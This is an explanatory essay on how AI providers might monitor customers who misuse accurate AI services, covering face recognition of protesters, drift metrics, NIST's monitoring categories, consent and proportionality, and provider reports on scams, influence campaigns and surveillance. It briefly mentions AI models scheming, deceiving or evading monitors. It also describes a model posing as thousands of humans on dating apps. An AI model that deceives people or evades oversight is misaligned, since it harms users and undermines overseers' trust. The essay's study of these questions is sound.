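# Monitoring deployed AI systems for misuse when their outputs are accurate

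## Why output quality does not reveal misuse

Companies that run AI systems continue to monitor them after release, mostly to check whether the answers are right, the system stays online and customers are happy. A smaller part of the monitoring concerns what people do with the answers. The International AI Safety Report (2026), an international review of the evidence on AI risks, describes monitoring after release as a second line of defence behind the safeguards that developers build into a model, and as useful against both malfunctions and misuse. These are separate problems, because a system can work exactly as its makers intended for a customer who is using it to harm somebody else.

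Suppose a customer of a face recognition service uploads photographs of a demonstration, and the service compares every face in the crowd with a collection of named portraits and returns a list of names. The customer is tracking protesters and wants to know who came, where they live and which other demonstrations they attended. Every name on the list is correct, so the company's engineers would see no sign of a problem in their accuracy figures.

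The provider is the company that runs the model and offers access to it. The customer here is a deployer, an organisation that builds a provider's model into its own product or work, and the user is whoever on its staff uploads the photographs. (Someone who talks to a chatbot on the provider's own website is a user with no deployer in between.) The protesters are affected third parties. The use harms them, but they did not use the system and are not party to the customer's agreement with the provider.

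Output quality means how accurate, reliable and relevant a system's outputs are for its task. Misuse means using a system to wrong or endanger others, or in a way that breaks the provider's rules, whatever the quality of the output. Misuse potential means how much a system could help someone who wants to misuse it. A face recognition service may have high misuse potential even if nobody has misused it and its only customer is a museum sorting its portraits.

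The European Court of Human Rights has ruled on a case close to the protest case. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow underground with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist then facing prosecution for repeated protests. The police found pictures of Glukhin on the messaging service Telegram, found out his name and address, and arrested him a week later. A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles (about 283 euros) for failing to give notice of his demonstration. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court held that Russia had violated his rights to private life and freedom of expression. Glukhin could hardly prove that the police had used face recognition on him, but the European Court saw no other explanation for how quickly they had identified him, and the Russian government did not deny it.

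The police had the right man, but the judges objected to the use of a highly intrusive technology to find and arrest a peaceful demonstrator. They also quoted a 2020 report by the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights that describes two harms. Faulty live identification can lead security forces to intervene without reason, and people stay away from demonstrations when they fear being identified. The second harm presumably grows as the technology improves. Kava and Karunakaran, in *Explained*, describe a current case before the Delhi High Court over police surveillance of a protest in the city. India has no dedicated law on face recognition.

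### Good answers, bad uses

Whether the output is good and whether the use is proper are different questions, so there are four combinations.

| | Good output | Poor output |
|---|---|---|
| **Proper use** | An office door recognises an employee who signed up for face entry, and opens. | The door fails to recognise her and she waits outside. |
| **Improper use** | A customer tracking protesters gets the right name for every face. | The same customer gets a wrong name and starts tracking someone who was never at the protest. |

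Checks on output quality separate accurate matches from inaccurate ones. That is what everyone wants for the office door, but for the customer tracking protesters, fixing the errors makes the misuse worse. The checks flag a wrong name as a fault, and when engineers respond by making the matching more accurate, the customer tracks fewer bystanders by mistake and more of the protesters it is targeting.

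The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, holds that face recognition is too dangerous in police hands "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). Someone who thinks this goes too far, and that some police searches are worth allowing, can still accept that accuracy figures will not determine which ones to allow.

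### What the usual checks measure

A service's error rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of requests, so it does not depend on who is asking or why. Suppose two customers upload the same thousand photographs of a march. One is the group that organised it, which wants to send its volunteers their own pictures, as they have asked, and the other is an employer looking for people to sack. The service returns the same names to both, so the error rate is the same for both, as is any other score based only on the photographs, the names returned and the true names.

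Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) explain in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works, that engineers often lack the correct answers while a system is running, so they use drift checks instead. A drift check compares recent inputs with older ones, because a model tends to do worse on data unlike the data it learned from. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum over all input types x of p(x) · log(p(x)/q(x)), where p(x) is the share of inputs of type x in the recent data and q(x) is their share in the older data. It is zero when the two mixtures match and grows as they become less alike.

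Suppose a customer's uploads used to be 90% single portraits and 10% crowds, and are now half and half. With natural logarithms, the divergence is about 0.51. The customer might have begun to track protesters, or might be a photographer who has moved from passport pictures to weddings. The divergence is the same in both cases. A sudden change is sometimes a reason to look for misuse, but drift cannot tell an engineer which kind of change has occurred. A drift check also doesn't help if the misuse was already part of the older data, since nothing has changed.

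User satisfaction is an even worse measure of misuse, because it reflects the opinion of the customer rather than the people harmed. The customer tracking protesters got what it paid for and would be less satisfied if the provider started refusing its requests, while the protesters receive no survey. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), records one practitioner's complaint that people either ignore automatic surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy. The study also cites research suggesting that affected groups may not know they can report anything.

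Quality monitoring was not designed to detect misuse, so this is not a criticism of it, but it does get most of the attention. Naveed and colleagues sorted the aims of the works they reviewed into 25 goals. The most common was detecting a decline in model performance, at 18.8% of all the goals they counted, followed by continuous evaluation of quality at 14.6%. Protecting privacy made up 1.3%. None of the 25 goals was finding customers who misuse a system. The review does discuss malicious inputs, but as attacks that make a model malfunction, which is a different problem from customers misusing a model that works correctly. Because it was a review of "monitoring", it may have missed some work on abuse that goes by another name.

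### When improvement makes things worse

The same improvement that makes a model more accurate can also make it more harmful when misused. In a hypothetical case, 2,000 people attend a demonstration, and a face recognition service can correctly name 60% of them, which gives a hostile customer 1,200 names. After the provider releases an upgrade that can name 98%, the customer has 1,960. The additional 760 are people whom poor lighting or a turned head used to protect. The upgrade also makes the service better at legitimate tasks, such as unlocking an office door for employees, and the provider's quality figures show only an improvement.

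Not every improvement raises misuse potential. A language model that gets better at recognising and declining dangerous requests may have less of it, and a provider can pair a more capable model with tighter limits on who can use it. Fewer wrong names also means fewer innocent people under suspicion. But a rise in output quality is not evidence that misuse potential has fallen, and if the misuser wants the same task done, it is some evidence that misuse potential has risen.

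### Where NIST puts misuse

The study by Rao and colleagues, which NIST published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, is a useful check on whether practitioners draw the same distinction. The team worked at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which handles AI testing. They began with 23 papers and a draft list of categories, which they compiled partly with the help of three language models. In April and May 2025 they held three online workshops, with 33 people from federal agencies, 26 outside experts and 157 members of NIST's AI consortium. These figures add up to 216, although the study gives the total as over 250. The team expanded their reading to 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted passages from the papers and remarks from the workshops into six categories of monitoring.

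| Category | What it is meant to establish | In the face recognition case |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Are the matches as accurate as at launch? |
| Operational | Whether the service is consistent across its infrastructure | Do results arrive on time? |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and of high quality | Can the customer's staff understand and rely on the results? |
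| Security | Whether the system is secure against attacks and misuse | Is someone breaking into the service, or turning it on protesters? |
| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, standards and guidelines | Do the law and the provider's rules allow this search? |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Are people staying away from demonstrations? |

The customer tracking protests passes the functionality check, because the system works as intended, and also passes on human factors, where Rao and colleagues put output quality. The problem should show up under security, whose definition mentions misuse, but the study's discussion of that category hardly covers customers with valid accounts and bad purposes. The sample remarks that illustrate it are about AI models scheming or evading their monitors, and the only security-specific obstacle the study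 describes is the difficulty of detecting deception by an AI system.

That customer appears under compliance instead, where one of the sample remarks is about making sure people follow a model's acceptable use policy, the provider's published rules on what the system may be used for. The problem of working out what users intend is under human factors. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that their categories overlap, which is not a serious fault in a classification. But it could matter in a company that divides its staff along the same lines. A security team looking for intruders may see only a paying customer, and a compliance team may be occupied with whether the company itself obeys the law.

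Under compliance, the study also lists "minimal tracking of terms of service violations" as a gap. This finding bears most directly on misuse, but the support for it is thin. A workshop participant said that other companies can adapt a model to produce child sexual abuse material, among other things, and that many organisations do not monitor for that. The study also cites earlier research by Klyman, who found little public information about how developers respond when someone breaks their rules. However, a company might track violations diligently and publish nothing about it. The workshop remarks come from notes rather than recordings, and nobody counted how many companies monitor for each kind of violation. Together, this is decent evidence that people in the field think violations go largely unmonitored, but weaker evidence that violations actually go unmonitored.

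### What a provider could look for instead

The suggestion that providers should monitor how customers use a service, rather than how well it serves them, predates ChatGPT. In *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable ‘Artificial Intelligence as a Service’* (2020), Javadi, Cloete and colleagues at the University of Cambridge wrote about companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft that rent out ready-made models for tasks like translation, object recognition and face recognition. The paper points out that these services are generic and that customers can start using them in a few clicks. One customer uses an object recognition service to run a warehouse, another uses the same service for video surveillance, and neither discusses its use with the provider.

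They gave several reasons why a provider might want to know about misuse. Its reputation suffers if a scandalous application turns out to run on its models. Its terms of service mean little if it never notices a breach. It is also more directly involved in what the customer does than a company that only rents out computers, because its model does the recognising and it earns money each time. They saw reasons for reluctance as well. Customers may not accept being monitored, and a provider that discovers illegal activity may take on legal duties it could have avoided by choosing to "play dumb".

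Much of the raw material exists already. Providers charge by the request, so they have to count requests, and their records can include the time, the size of the input and the address it came from. A provider could also examine the images and the results, at a much greater cost to privacy. For vision and face services Javadi and colleagues proposed these warning signs:

- a high rate of face detection requests, many faces in one image, or many different faces over time, any of which may point to surveillance of a population
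- repeated attempts to find one particular person in images from different settings, which may mean that the customer is tracking them
- objects that suggest a controversial application, such as placards

A provider can learn more from signs of misuse in combination. A customer who looks only for placards might be a newspaper sorting its archive, and one who looks only for faces could have almost any purpose, but a customer who keeps looking for both in the same images may well be screening protests. The provider can use this pattern to distinguish tracking protesters from face recognition at an office door, without knowing whether any match was correct.

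A list of signs only covers misuse that somebody has thought of. To catch other misuse, Javadi and colleagues suggested comparing each customer's use with its own past use, which would flag a sudden jump in face recognition requests, and with other customers' use, on the assumption that most organisations behave properly and outliers deserve a look. The comparison with past use is a drift check applied to misuse, and it has the same weakness, since a change in use is not necessarily misuse. Javadi and colleagues acknowledged that such patterns will often "only be indicative of possible misuse", but thought this much better than a provider knowing nothing.

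That is plausible, but Javadi and colleagues did not test it. Their paper is a proposal, with no working system and no count of how many harmless customers would show the same signs. For example, a photographer selling pictures to marathon runners would send many faces, in large crowds, at a high rate. Some providers already had blunt limits on the same behaviour. Microsoft capped the rate of requests to its face service, and Amazon detected no more than 100 faces in an image, though Javadi and colleagues could not tell whether Amazon set that limit with surveillance in mind.

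Five years later, records of this sort helped decide a real case. In May 2025 Microsoft announced that, after interviewing dozens of employees and examining documents, it had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken its terms of service (Microsoft, 2025). On 6 August The Guardian reported that a military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store phone calls collected through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit such use, and the company opened a second review. On 25 September its president told staff that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, and that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within the ministry (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*).

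The reviewers worked from Microsoft's own business records and did not open the customer's files. The evidence included the ministry's storage consumption in the Netherlands and its use of AI services. The reviewers did not consider whether those services worked well. Microsoft did not discover the problem from these records alone. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not access without breaking its privacy commitments to customers. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* leaves the findings unchanged and lists the company's next steps, which include closer review before it signs national security contracts and a new channel for employees to report concerns about how customers use its technology.

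## Deciding whether monitoring is justified when users consent

The customer tracking protesters accepted the provider's terms when it opened its account, and those terms very likely allow the provider to look for abuse. The provider can therefore say that the customer consented. This could mean that the customer agreed to use the service or that it agreed to be monitored while using it, but the people in the photographs did not agree to anything in either case.

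| Consent | What it can justify | What it cannot justify |
|---|---|---|
| The user's consent to the service | Processing the user's inputs to produce an answer | Reading the inputs for another purpose, or harming someone else |
| The user's consent to monitoring | Checking that user's activity for the misuse that the terms describe | Unlimited scrutiny, or scrutiny of people the user writes about |
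| The affected third party's consent | The use itself, as far as it affects that person | The same use against anyone who did not agree |

Third parties affected by a use of AI have usually not consented to it. This alone does not prove that the use is wrong, since a journalist who asks a chatbot to go through a minister's expenses does not need the minister's permission. But the provider cannot answer third parties' objections by pointing to its customer's consent. In *Disconsents*, a survey of consent across American law, Levinson and Pozen (2026) explain that deals between willing parties get the benefit of the doubt because both sides presumably gain, but not when the deals burden people who never agreed to them.

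Monitoring also affects third parties. A user who tells a chatbot about her sister's illness may have agreed to let an automated monitor check the conversation for possible misuse, but her sister has not.

### What accepting the terms is worth

Most people accept terms without reading them. Levinson and Pozen cite an experiment in which people registered for a fake social media site, and 98% missed a clause signing over their firstborn children as payment. People who do read the terms may not learn much, because AI developers' privacy documents are often unclear, according to Stanford University's *Study exposes privacy risks of AI chatbot conversations* (2025).

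Clearer documents would be of limited help. In *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2011) argues that the consent model rests on the false assumption that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree. Someone who opens a chatbot account cannot know which of their future conversations a monitor will flag, or who will then read them.

An old reply, which Levinson and Pozen take from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, is that customers do not agree to each clause of a standard contract but give a "blanket assent" to any terms that are not unreasonable or indecent. This probably makes some monitoring clauses binding. But whether a clause binds the user then depends on whether the monitoring is reasonable, which her consent was supposed to establish.

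Consent still carries some moral weight, because a user who has had fair notice can choose another service or keep some subjects to herself. A large deployer whose lawyers negotiated the contract has consented more fully than a teenager who clicked a button. Levinson and Pozen treat consent as carrying less moral weight the more power the other party has and the less the consenting person understands. By that standard, an ordinary user's consent to monitoring carries fairly little weight.

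### Uses that consent cannot legitimise

Selinger and Hartzog (2019), in *The Inconsentability of Facial Surveillance*, argue that nobody can validly consent to face surveillance at all. They build on a book by the legal scholar Nancy Kim about the limits of consent. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A person's consent is valid only if she can understand what she risks by giving it.
2. The risks of face surveillance to an individual are "impossibly opaque".
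3. So individual consent to face surveillance is not valid.
4. Even if it were, face surveillance damages interests in autonomy and obscurity that people hold collectively, and one person cannot waive these for everyone else.
5. So consent cannot legitimise face surveillance.

Obscurity here means being hard to find or recognise. Suppose 1,000 people join a march, and 900 of them once enrolled their faces with a service to skip a queue at the airport. An investigator can use the service to identify those 900, which leaves 100 unknown faces, few enough to work through by hand. By enrolling, the 900 made the other 100 easier to find, even if the service makes no mistakes.

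Of the two main premises, the one about opaque risks seems weaker. Patients consent to operations whose risks they understand poorly, and the usual response is to require better explanations, not to conclude that they can't consent to surgery. Perhaps the risks of face recording are harder to understand, since someone could match a face recorded today against cameras that nobody has built yet. The premise about collective interests is harder to reject. But if it is right, the quality of anyone's consent doesn't matter, because a harm to everybody is a reason to restrict the practice even among people who understand it perfectly.

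Hartzog and Selinger are sceptical of milder uses as well. When Facebook made its face recognition opt-in, they wrote in *Why You Can't Really Consent to Facebook's Facial Recognition* (2019) that the offer reflected "superficial views of autonomy and consent". Their doubts about verification (checking that a person is who she claims to be) would also apply to face recognition that unlocks an office door, which seems too strong if the employee can use a key card instead. Diane Poitras, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee, took a middle position. She doubted that citizens can give informed consent to such a complex technology, and suggested that the law authorise some uses and prohibit others even where people agree (openparliament.ca).

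The argument is also an objection to monitoring. Chatbot users cannot foresee what may follow from a monitored conversation either, and people lose something collectively when they come to expect machines to read their private writing. If consent cannot legitimise face surveillance, clicking "I accept" probably cannot legitimise reading everyone's conversations. Defenders of monitoring need reasons that would hold even if users' consent were worth very little.

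### Three arguments for monitoring

The most familiar argument appeals to harm:

1. Some users will use the system to do serious harm to people who never agreed to it.
2. A company that can prevent serious harm to others at a reasonable cost ought to do so.
3. Monitoring prevents some of this harm at a reasonable cost.
4. So the provider ought to monitor.

Few people would dispute that a service with millions of users will have some who do harm. Whether the company has a duty to prevent that harm is more contentious, because many people think that a bystander may help but need not. Some professionals do have such a duty. In the *Tarasoff* case of 1976, a court held that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues,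 2026) mentions a proposal to give AI companies a narrow version of this duty. However, a company that runs a general-purpose chatbot does not normally have a therapist's relationship with its users.

Whether monitoring prevents harm is an empirical question, and it can fail even when it detects the right person. In June 2025 OpenAI suspended an account after its systems and staff found conversations about gun violence. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada.

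A second argument tries to show that the provider is more than a bystander:

1. The provider's system does part of the harmful task each time the user makes a request.
2. Anyone who keeps contributing to a harm should take reasonable steps to find out about it and stop.
3. Some monitoring is a reasonable step.
4. So the provider should do some monitoring.

A provider takes part each time a customer uses its model, and it can refuse the next request, at least while the model runs on its own machines. It is like a locksmith who opens a different door for the same customer every night without asking whose house it is. A hardware shop that sells a crowbar, by contrast, has no further part in what the buyer does with it.

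A phone company also contributes to every call, but hardly anyone wants it to listen in. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, who makes a similar comparison and thinks people would be reluctant to have Google monitor emails and report on them. One can reply that a chatbot composes new words, while an email company carries its customers' words. That difference matters when the model names the faces in a crowd or solves a step in making a weapon, but much less when the user is only confiding in it. A provider that relies on this argument should therefore look mainly for harmful help from its system, rather than for alarming statements by users.

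Providers cannot rely only on checks before release, because testers cannot foresee every use and safeguards fail. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, notes in a 2025 commentary that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the restrictions built into models, and concludes that developers need monitoring so that they can respond quickly to the first cases of misuse. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, compares monitoring after release with practice in other industries, such as medicines, where the US Food and Drug Administration tracks a drug's effects across the population. When customers misuse a system that works as intended, such as the face service, testers have no fault to find before release.

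This shows that testing leaves a gap, but the comparison with medicines makes monitoring look a little better than it should. Unlike people who misuse an AI system, patients with side effects mostly want somebody to notice them. Providers can also narrow the gap without monitoring anyone, for instance by leaving a dangerous ability out of the model or offering it only to customers they have vetted.

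### Privacy as appropriate flow

Monitoring could be done for good reasons and still wrong the people it covers. Nissenbaum (2004) gives the most useful account of how this might happen, arguing in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* that privacy requires information to move in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. If a patient tells her doctor about a symptom, the doctor can tell a specialist without violating her privacy. Telling her employer would violate it, even though the information is the same and she disclosed it freely.

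In this theory, a flow of information has five elements: the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the condition under which it is shared, such as confidentiality or consent. Changing any of them creates a new flow, which needs its own justification. Cheon and colleagues apply this to chatbots, starting from the principle that a company uses conversations only to produce responses. Scanning the same conversations for misuse changes the purpose. An employee who reads a flagged conversation is a new recipient, and so are the police if the company then informs them.

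They accept scanning and human review to prevent abuse if the company discloses the scope and standards. They demand much stricter conditions for sharing anything with the state, and they put the burden of justification on the company. Setting different conditions for different kinds of monitoring seems better than asking whether users have "given up" their privacy, because a user can reasonably accept an automated scan for weapons instructions and object to an employee browsing through her conversations.

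The theory has become perhaps the dominant one among policy-minded scholars of law and computer science, according to *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*. Its weakness is that it needs a source for its norms. *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) objects that a theory built on existing norms cannot condemn a bad practice once it is established. With chatbots, the practice is too new to have many settled norms, and Cheon and colleagues say openly that their starting principle is their own moral choice, not something they observed among users.

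Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Each person judged 30 invented scenarios in which someone else received their conversations. Asking for consent, anonymising the conversations and removing personal details affected how acceptable people found the sharing. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, although the recipients ranged from a hospital to a government agency and the purposes from personalised advertising to fighting terrorism.

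This seems to conflict with Nissenbaum's theory, which gives the recipient a central role, and with the assumption that users will accept scrutiny if the cause is good. But every scenario involved giving conversations to an outsider, and people might object less when the provider itself searches for misuse.

### Private police, silence and thoughtcrime

Civil liberties groups worry that monitoring turns companies into police. Police need a suspicion before they can get a search warrant, whereas a provider that monitors everyone searches first and then decides who is suspicious, using criteria it wrote itself. In a December 2025 statement, the Electronic Frontier Foundation compares chat logs to a handwritten diary and insists that American police need a warrant to obtain them. The statement is about government demands, not providers' own monitoring for misuse. But the warrant requirement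 protects users less if companies volunteer what the police would otherwise need a warrant to get.

In Canada, the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms warns in *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that proposals made after Tumbler Ridge could bring private conversations with AI under state surveillance and may violate the right against unreasonable search. Some supporters of regulation share part of this concern. In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy calls for immediate regulation of chatbots but cautions against putting reporting first. Geist (2026) takes a similar position in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*.

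However, a provider mostly responds to misuse by withdrawing its own help, not by doing police work. It declines a request, issues a warning or closes an account, which it generally has the right to do, just as a bartender may refuse to serve a drunk customer. The objection is much stronger against referrals, in which a company reports a user to the police on its own initiative. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) finds that the criteria, numbers and error rates of these decisions are almost entirely hidden from the public.

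Monitoring may also stop people from asking questions they have good reason to ask. EFF gives as examples how to get abortion pills, how to stay safe at a protest and how to escape an abusive relationship. There is little evidence on chatbots, so Cheon and colleagues rely on an analogy with government surveillance. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American government surveillance in 2013, views of privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles fell, and so did searches for terms people thought might attract the government's attention.

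The survey by Tran and colleagues, however, gives some evidence that worry about privacy does not silence everyone. On average, respondents doubted that their conversations would remain private, yet 47% had discussed health with ChatGPT and 35% had discussed their personal finances. The survey could not count the questions that people decided not to ask. A provider can make people less reluctant to ask questions by monitoring for only a few serious kinds of misuse and publishing the list. A woman planning to leave a violent husband then has less to fear, as long as she believes the list and the monitor does not flag her by mistake.

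Monitoring also raises the fear of being punished for thoughts. In September 2026 a woman in Florida wrote to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. She now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, 2026). According to Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026), she had treated Claude like a diary. The article cites an arrest report saying that Claude's safety systems flagged the messages and a person reviewed them. Anthropic had not confirmed the case. Cheon and colleagues note that some laws on threats assume that the threat reached another person, or at least that another person could see it, so it is unclear whether words written only to an AI count.

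Many people have violent thoughts that they never act on, and crime novelists write such thoughts down as part of their job. A provider can handle fiction fairly well by judging the help requested rather than the theme. A novelist needs a convincing scene but almost never needs a procedure that works. A working procedure would work just as well outside the novel, so the provider can refuse to supply it without judging the author's character.

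That reply does not work for threats, because a person making a threat may not be asking for help. In these cases, Cheon and colleagues would allow a referral only when a human reviewer has found a serious risk to life or physical safety from facts in the conversation. Normally the danger must also be imminent and the target identifiable, with a narrow exception for concrete preparations such as obtaining a weapon. They want courts to decide separately whether the state may punish someone for the conversation itself. This separates preventing an attack from punishing an idea, though it would not satisfy everyone who objects to monitoring.

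### A proportionality test

Whether monitoring is justified depends on what the provider is looking for and the methods it uses. A proportionality test compares what a measure achieves with the burden it places on the people subject to it. The table applies this test to two cases: a user who seeks help with a mass-casualty weapon, and a user who breaks the terms by sharing her account with a flatmate.

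| Question | Mass-casualty weapon | Shared account |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity:** how bad is the harm, and can anyone undo it? | Many deaths, which nobody can undo | The provider loses part of a subscription fee |
| **Likelihood:** how often would it happen without monitoring? | Very rarely | Often |
| **Effectiveness:** how much of it would monitoring prevent? | Uncertain, perhaps a modest share | Probably most of it |
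| **Intrusion:** what does monitoring cost everyone else? | A scan of all conversations, with people reading a few | A scan of all conversations for signs of a second writer |
| **Less intrusive options:** would something milder do nearly as well? | Refusals and vetting help but leave a gap | Yes, counting simultaneous sign-ins |

The first four questions fit into a rough formula. Let b be the share of conversations that would lead to the harm, H the size of each harm, e the share of that harm that monitoring prevents, and c the average burden of the intrusion per conversation. Monitoring N conversations prevents harm of N·b·e·H and imposes a burden of N·c. The N cancels, so the benefit outweighs the burden only if b·e·H is greater than c. Having many users therefore does not by itself justify monitoring, because the number of innocent people the provider watches grows as fast as the number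 of harms it might prevent.

If one conversation in a billion would lead to an attack that kills 1,000 people, and monitoring would prevent three in ten such attacks, then monitoring a billion conversations would save 300 lives on average. These numbers are invented, but even if the estimate of 300 is a hundred times too high, monitoring would still save three lives. That seems enough to justify an automated scan in which staff read only the flagged conversations, unless one thinks no number of lives can justify reading private messages without a specific suspicion.

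The case for monitoring here is also a problem for services that prevent it. In May 2026, Meta launched a WhatsApp mode in which it cannot read users' conversations with its AI. Christakis points out that a provider cannot step in to prevent harm if it cannot see the conversation. Such a service must rely on the model alone to refuse dangerous requests.

Likelihood and effectiveness both favour monitoring in the shared account case, but it is still not justified. The loss is small and falls on the provider, which can detect most account sharing without reading conversations. The intrusion also matters even if no human reads them. Hartzog, Selinger and Gunawan (2024), in *Privacy Nicks*, argue that the law helps people get used to being watched by ignoring small, frequent losses of privacy. A provider that scanned conversations for every trivial breach would also help people get used to being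 watched, even though its users had accepted the same terms as in the weapon case.

Each measure has to pass the test on its own. A scan for weapons instructions will sometimes flag a chemistry student. The provider then has to justify letting an employee read her conversation, and separately justify anything it does afterwards. If her question was innocent, the employee should clear the flag and not read her other conversations. If it was worrying but vague, Cheon and colleagues would normally prefer warning her or restricting her account to calling the police.

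## Defining the misuses to watch for

"Misuse" is too broad a term to monitor for, since it covers both ransomware attacks and password sharing, so a provider needs a list of specific misuses. The table lists nine and shows where signs of each usually appear: in one message, across a conversation, in an account's history, across many accounts, or only outside the service. These placements are rough, since a careless criminal may reveal the misuse in a single message.

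| Misuse | Who suffers | What a good output contributes | Where the sign usually appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | People and organisations whose systems or data the attacker reaches | Code that works | Conversation or account |
| Fraud | People who lose money | Fluent messages and believable personas | Account or many accounts |
| Covert influence campaigns | Audiences misled about who is speaking, and the people smeared | Natural writing in the local language | Many accounts, or outside |
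| Surveillance and repression | Dissidents, journalists, religious minorities and their families | Correct names and places, or working software | Account |
| Sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | The children and adults depicted, and children generally | A realistic image | Message |
| Planned violence | The intended victims | Correct practical details, or nothing | Message or conversation |
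| Weapons | Anyone the weapon might kill or injure | Sound engineering or science | Conversation or account, with the purpose often visible only outside |
| Stalking | The person followed, often a former partner | A correct address or daily routine | Conversation, with the relationship often visible only outside |
| Resale and copying of the model | The provider, and people whose data resellers collect | The answers themselves, which are what the copier wants | Many accounts |

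In most rows, the model's output contributes to a harm that happens somewhere else. Sexual images are an exception, because making the image is already a harm. With planned violence, the output may contribute nothing, and the provider is worried about what the user wrote, as in the Tumbler Ridge case.

### Fraud and influence campaigns

Like exporters, scammers mostly want a chatbot for good writing in a language they don't speak. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network of ChatGPT accounts, probably in or around the Cambodian city of Poipet, that ran investment, romance, gambling and police impersonation scams at the same time. Its members used ChatGPT to translate messages to victims and to make images of forged passports and legal notices. Some also kept records of workers' debts and fines, and a few conversations mentioned escape attempts, so some of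 the users may have been trafficked. OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp, then banned the accounts and shared what it knew with other companies and the authorities.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), from February, covers two more operations that very likely came from Cambodia. One posed as a dating agency for young Indonesian men, and passed them from a chatbot "receptionist" to a human "mentor" who pressed them to pay for a series of tasks. The other posed as law firms that could recover money for people whom scammers had already robbed. Its most common use of ChatGPT was translation, sometimes with a request to write in the style of a lawyer. A monitor that sees one such message sees a polite legal letter. The same "attorney" turning up at several firms is a much better sign, but it takes more than one conversation to notice. (In isolated cases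 the scammers were more forthcoming, and asked for tax advice giving their occupation as "scammer".)

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a dating business whose misuse of Claude was even harder to recognise from single conversations. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as over 4,700 people, and the apps advertised the service as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The instructions to Claude looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and neither the deception nor the payments were visible in any conversation. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the other AI companies whose models the studio was using. Anthropic (2025) had reported a romance scam bot that operated on a smaller scale.

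In influence campaigns, the deception is often about who is speaking. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes accounts, probably run from China, that posted on X blaming data centres for higher electricity bills and linked to legitimate news stories about the power grid. A fact-checker might have passed many of the posts, but the campaign was deceptive because the writers posed as Americans. OpenAI found almost no engagement with the posts. It also has a commercial interest in how Americans feel about data centres, so readers should probably give more weight to its observations than to its account of why the campaign matters.

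In one case from the February report, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked in mid-October 2025 for help planning a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was soon to become Japan's prime minister and had criticised human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia. The plan included complaints to Japanese politicians from fake foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

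Other status reports from this user described "cyber special operations" with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and over 100 tactics for silencing critics. One described a fake obituary and gravestone photographs for a living dissident, Jie Lijian. OpenAI banned the account and searched the internet for traces of the operations. It found a 2023 news report of the fake obituary. It also found the Takaichi campaign's hashtag on several platforms, but the posts had hardly any audience.

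ChatGPT contributed very little to the harassment here by editing a status report. A provider that ranked cases by how much its model had helped would have put this one near the bottom, yet the editing requests exposed a large programme of repression. The same was true of a Russian operation in OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, whose operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to their boss. The operation ran a fake think tank in Latin America and, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), was the first that OpenAI had placed in Category 5 of the Breakout Scale, which rates the impact of influence campaigns from 1 to 6.

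Sometimes an account's activity shows only a small part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) traces a campaign from some AI-generated social media posts to a supposed Israeli institute, a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" favorable to Russia. Most of this activity took place outside ChatGPT.

### Surveillance and repression

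One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used the model to engineer an interception platform for Mali's state intelligence service. Anthropic found that the platform covered about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks and could produce a file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, and the subscriber had the check for one removed. Claude wrote software and never saw the intercepted calls. Anthropic banned the account, which stopped further design work, but the platform still runs on the agency's own machines with a different model.

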